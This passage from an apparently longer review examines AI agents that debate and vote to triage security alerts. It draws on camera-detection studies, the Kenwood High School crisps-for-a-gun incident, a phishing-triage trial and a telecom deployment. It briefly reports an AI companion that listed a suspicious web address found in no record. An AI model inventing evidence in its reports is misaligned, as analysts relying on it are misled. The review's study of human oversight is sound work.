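Evidence about newer models is thinner. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still uses the man at the door to illustrate the problem. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on a related task, rating the urgency of emergency calls from written transcripts. Each transcript came in two versions, one of which described the suspect as a Black man. In three of five scenarios, the description made no overall difference to the ratings. In the other two,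 it had effects in opposite directions. One effect was a slightly higher urgency rating, in English only, for a man behaving aggressively outside a bar. Because the study used text, it does not settle how current models react to people on camera. *FairLens* (2026) includes questions that could test this, such as whether a person in an image appears suspicious.

### Mixing model families

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to build the agents on different models. The veto calculation suggests that this has a modest benefit, and the results of experiments with larger groups are mostly consistent with that.

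Bugaud compared a vote of all 17 vision-language models with a vote of eight, one from each family. The smaller group scored 86.63% on everyday pictures, almost the same as the full group's 86.70%, and the two tied on a second set. On questions that required reading text in images, the smaller group scored 85.13% and the full group 85.87%. Adding nine more models from the same families therefore made almost no difference on two of the three sets. But the best single model scored 86.29% on everyday pictures, so both votes improved on it by less than half a percentage point.

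Giving every model family equal influence also introduced errors. When all 17 models voted within their families and each family then cast one weighted vote, the system recovered some correct answers that related models had outvoted, but weak families overrode other correct answers. On everyday pictures, the change corrected 375 answers and introduced 404 new errors.

A developer's name is only a rough guide to how differently two models behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to measure the difference directly. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and used compression software to measure how much structure two models' responses shared. Responses that share many patterns compress much better together than apart. After removing the effects of length and character frequency,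 the researchers picked the most diverse teams of five and tested them on unrelated questions. By majority vote, these teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable teams. Picking teams whose responses differed in meaning removed fewer errors.

That gain depended on the voting rule. When four of the five models had to agree before the team answered, the diverse teams answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. A two-agent veto also requires agreement, so more diverse agents would remove more false alarms but dismiss more real threats, unless each agent flagged clips more readily.

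Debate between different models has produced weaker results than voting. Li, Duan and colleagues mixed three small models in each debate and compared the results with those from teams of copies of a single model.

| Debate method and questions | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Standard debate, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
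| One agent must oppose, text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| One agent must oppose, images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Different reasoning methods, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Different reasoning methods, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

The mixed team beat the best single-model team in only one of the six comparisons, though it was always far better than the worst. Mixing models is therefore useful mainly for avoiding a poor choice when one does not know which model suits the task.

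Having the agents reason in different ways helped more on images, even when they all ran on the same model. One agent answered directly, and the other two followed different step-by-step procedures for analysing the picture. On images, this form of debate outscored a single answer by 0.1 to 6.0 points and standard debate by 0.2 to 3.0 points across all five models tested. On text questions, it scored below a single answer with every model. Li, Duan and colleagues suggest that images contain more information for a second approach to find.

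The value of diversity also varies with the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranged from −0.45 on a task about molecules to +0.50 on a route-planning problem. Two models that complement each other on security logs may fail together on night footage, so a site owner would need to measure the correlation on the site's own logs and footage.

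### Other sensors and evidence from the image

Using different models cannot recover a detail that the camera never recorded, but another type of sensor might capture it. A thermal camera can show a warm body where an ordinary camera shows only darkness. Adding sound helped slightly in the experiments on violent video. Adding more cameras of the same kind is less certain to help, because it can increase false alarms, as it did in the computer-generated rooms.

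When the detail is in the picture, the assessor can ask the describer to mark the pixels that show it, such as those showing a hand, instead of accepting a reworded description. The best support for this approach is indirect. *AnomalyClaw* compares images side by side, but those comparisons may account for only part of the system's improvement.

Genpei Zhang's results suggest that asking the describer to point to a region is not enough, because a model can name a region and still answer without using it. They also suggest a check, in which the system could blur the cited region and ask the question again. If the answer and its probability stay the same, the region probably had little influence on the answer, and the assessor should not count it as new evidence. The check needs a second call to the model and works best with access to its probabilities, which some commercial services do not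 provide. It also cannot show that the describer read the region correctly. A describer that mistakes the fence's shadow for a pair of legs would pass, since blurring the shadow would change its answer.

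## Records from alert systems in use

No published record of an alert system in use appears to compare its performance with and without debate between agents. Operators have published alert counts, response times and accounts of individual failures. These records cannot establish whether debate reduces false alarms, but they do cover how people respond after the software raises or dismisses an alert, which most of the experiments left out.

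### How many alerts people receive

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, five of them in the UK. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. The split may be because analysts handle false alarms every day but learn of a missed attack only if something else reveals it.

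The study did not count alerts, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate. The analysts attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", their term for the benign positives described earlier. For example, an alert may flag an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. Agents would need to know about the old system to dismiss that alert correctly.

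For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, about 79,000 a day. Yang's slides for the study (2024) identify the site as a US supercomputing centre and list 227 reports of real attacks there over 20 years, about 11 a year. One attack can set off many alerts, so these figures do not give the system's precision.

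The newer figures come mostly from surveys. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which a typical team of seven investigates 37%. Antipov's Russian article on AI investigators, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (2026), cites a survey of 1,450 specialists with nearly 3,000 alerts a day and 63% left unhandled. Companies that sell security software paid for both surveys, and the numbers are respondents' estimates. Still, the results are consistent enough to suggest that many teams never look at most of their alerts.

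### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn detained a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A camera system had mistaken his bag of crisps for a gun. The system, Omnilert, searches images from more than 7,000 school cameras for objects that look like firearms. Its alerts go to trained safety staff, who are supposed to check them before anyone calls the police.

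Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert issued an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 pm:** Three people reviewed the alert and cancelled it. They were the school system's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police.
- **7:17 pm:** The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct.
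- **7:23 pm:** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The police came because of a phone call made 11 minutes after the cancellation. Principals and other administrators receive Omnilert's alerts and cancellations for information only. According to The Baltimore Banner, a school system spokesperson first said the principal had not known about the cancellation, then revised that explanation that Thursday. The official timeline does not record whether she had seen the cancellation.

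The student told a local television station, in an interview quoted by KVIA, that about eight police cars pulled up. Police showed him the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. The county police defended their response, but WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers at the scene doubting the alert.

A debate before 7:04 might have prevented the alert, and without it the principal would have had nothing to report. The reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, apparently from the image alone, so the image probably showed enough to identify the bag. If the assessor had asked what shape the object was and whether it had printing on it, the describer might have recognised it.

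The debate could also have failed. Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* quotes Omnilert's spokesperson, who blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student was holding it. Those same features might have misled the describer a second time, or misled two different models. A leading question that assumed the student had a gun in his hand would have made a second mistake more likely.

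Debate could not have fixed what went wrong after 7:06, because people had already reviewed the alert a second time and reached the right answer while the original warning was still circulating. Another correct verdict would have helped only if it had reached the principal, the school's officer and the precinct. Withholding the alert from administrators until a reviewer had validated it would have kept the false warning from spreading, but staff would then learn of a real gun a minute or two later.

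The school system's remedies concern communication. It promised reminders in annual training and told administrators to take any concerns to its safety or school directors, while the police agreed to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. The update does not include the number of alerts the cameras raise or the number the reviewers cancel, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A few weeks later, WMAR reported in *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* that police had searched Parkville High School after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon.

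### What analysts do when an AI calls an email safe

At Kenwood, a person acted on a warning that reviewers had withdrawn. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and trust a wrong dismissal. Antipov opens by claiming that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it. The claim very probably comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, whose figures match.

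*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that Microsoft sells for sorting suspected phishing emails. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts, each with a plausible justification taken from another email.

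The 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and was told that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time. A control group of 52 worked without the verdicts or reasons. A third group of 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know that an AI was involved.

| Email and agent's verdict | What the table counts | With AI verdict | Without AI |
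|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, called malicious | Analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, called safe | Analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, called malicious (planted) | Analyst raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, called safe (planted) | Analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The "three times" figure comes from the last row, although the ratio is closer to 2.7. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages represent about 26 misses among 56 analysts and nine among 52. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 46 percentage points.

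A "safe" verdict also made analysts more accurate on harmless emails. They seem to have become more willing to call any email harmless, without getting better at recognising attacks. A rough signal detection calculation supports this, because it puts the distance between the two kinds of email at about 1.3 standard deviations without the verdict and 1.2 with it. The order of the emails may also have contributed, since the planted "safe" email always came among the harmless ones, after the suspected attacks. Comparing the first group with the third would have separated the two causes, but Bono reports these error rates only for the first group and the control group.

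In the actual product, nobody reviews an email that the agent calls safe. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. For an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, he calculates that automatic closing would raise precision from 42% to 88% and let analysts find five times as many attacks per minute. Overall recall would be 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. That drop was not statistically significant after adjusting for experience, but analysts cannot catch attacks that the agent closes as safe, so overall recall could not exceed 80%.

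The same problem applies to alerts that the agents dismiss. Suppose they wrongly dismiss 100 real threats. If the rates in the trial carried over, analysts who reviewed the cases without seeing the agents' verdict would catch 83, and analysts who saw it would catch 54. If the system closed the cases automatically, analysts would catch none. Human review of dismissals is therefore useful, but analysts who see the verdict do not judge independently of the agents. This supports requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, as Tsegai and colleagues did in AIDA.

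The rates may not apply to debate, because Bono's analysts saw one agent's conclusion and a short justification. A record showing that a second agent had objected and lost the debate might reassure analysts more, or it might give them a specific doubt to investigate.

### A multi-agent system in a telecom network

InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system that protects the core of a large operator's 5G network. A conventional statistical program first scores the incoming data and passes on only unusual events. A triage agent classifies these events, a second agent writes new detection rules, and a third proposes responses, such as isolating a machine. A fourth agent supplies information about the network, and a reviewer decides whether the system may carry out a proposal.

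The reviewer sends each proposal to a program that applies written rules, then approves it, rejects it or refers it to a human analyst without any debate. In the example policy, the system can isolate something automatically only if the action is reversible and affects at most 0.2% of customer traffic, and the agent that proposed it gives a confidence of at least 0.9. An agent that is confident but wrong about whether an attack is happening could therefore have its proposal approved, as long as the response looked safe.

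The operator reports four results:

- It detects and responds to incidents about 40% faster on average.
- The agents have written more than 80 detection rules.
- The human work needed for a new rule has fallen from about three hours to 15 minutes.
- The system monitors up to 20 network functions at once.

The operator measured the time savings itself, by comparing the system with its predecessor on the same classes of incident. The article gives neither the number of incidents nor the original response times. Its statement that nobody would otherwise have written the 80 rules is a judgement, and the number of rules does not show how well they work. The article reports no false-alarm rate, miss rate or test without the reviewer, although a sample message between agents sets a target false-positive rate of at most 0.5% for a new rule.

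The system's status is also unclear. InfoQ presents it as a current production pattern, but CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (June 2026) describes what appears to be the same system, at the French operator Orange, as still in development, with a rollout under way.

Faster responses can coincide with more misses. In a simulation reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, human reviewers checked every alert and contained 32 of 73 attack cases, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the model could isolate machines and close alerts itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the system contained only 17 cases. The median covers only contained attacks, so the attacks the model dismissed did not raise it.

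*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examines individual verdicts at a working security operations centre, where an AI companion drafted reports for analysts. In all seven outright disagreements, the companion had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Some of these disagreements were about definitions, since the analysts counted traffic as benign if the network had already blocked it.

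The companion also made plainer errors. It misunderstood one ticket whose alert linked to a record of known malware as background documentation. On another ticket, it listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. A second agent could have caught the invented address without new evidence by checking the draft against the records. On 12 tickets, however, analysts had to supply details such as the user or device themselves, and a second agent with the same tools would have lacked those details too.

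### Misses that nobody counts

Field records are better at revealing false alarms than misses, because people investigate alerts but seldom recheck dismissals. Suppose debate is used to screen the 1,008 alerts from the earlier camera example, and it dismisses 900 of them, including three of the nine real threats. The operator investigates the other 108 and finds six threats. Precision has risen from 0.9% to 5.6%, and the operator knows of no misses. But recall has fallen from 90% to 60%, because the system now misses four of the ten threats.

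*ADR* (2026) reports on a deployed system that looks for security threats in companies' use of AI agents and sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of these sessions to be real threats, 49% to be false positives, and 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the companies' own security testers. They labelled only the sessions they received, so these figures don't measure how many threats the system missed. Similarly, the first program in the telecom network discards events that look ordinary before any agent examines them.

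People usually discover that an alert was wrongly dismissed only when the attack causes visible harm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target, where a new detection tool had found the malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. In a 2026 survey reported by IT-Online, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. The survey does not show how many uninvestigated alerts were harmless, or how many were signs of attacks that nobody has noticed.

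Yang and colleagues set out to compare alerts with separate reports of real attacks. This can reveal missed attacks, but only those that someone eventually discovered. An operator can also recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, but when threats are rare, a small sample can easily contain none. In the camera example, a sample of 100 of the 900 dismissed alerts would have a 70% chance of containing none of the three real threats. The operator would need to recheck about 570 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

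Bono's results suggest that reviewers should recheck alerts before seeing the agents' verdict. Even then, the reviewer's answer is an imperfect standard, since analysts without AI missed 17% of the malicious emails that carried planted verdicts. Staged intrusions avoid that problem because the operator knows in advance which alerts should be flagged and can count how many the agents dismiss as false alarms.
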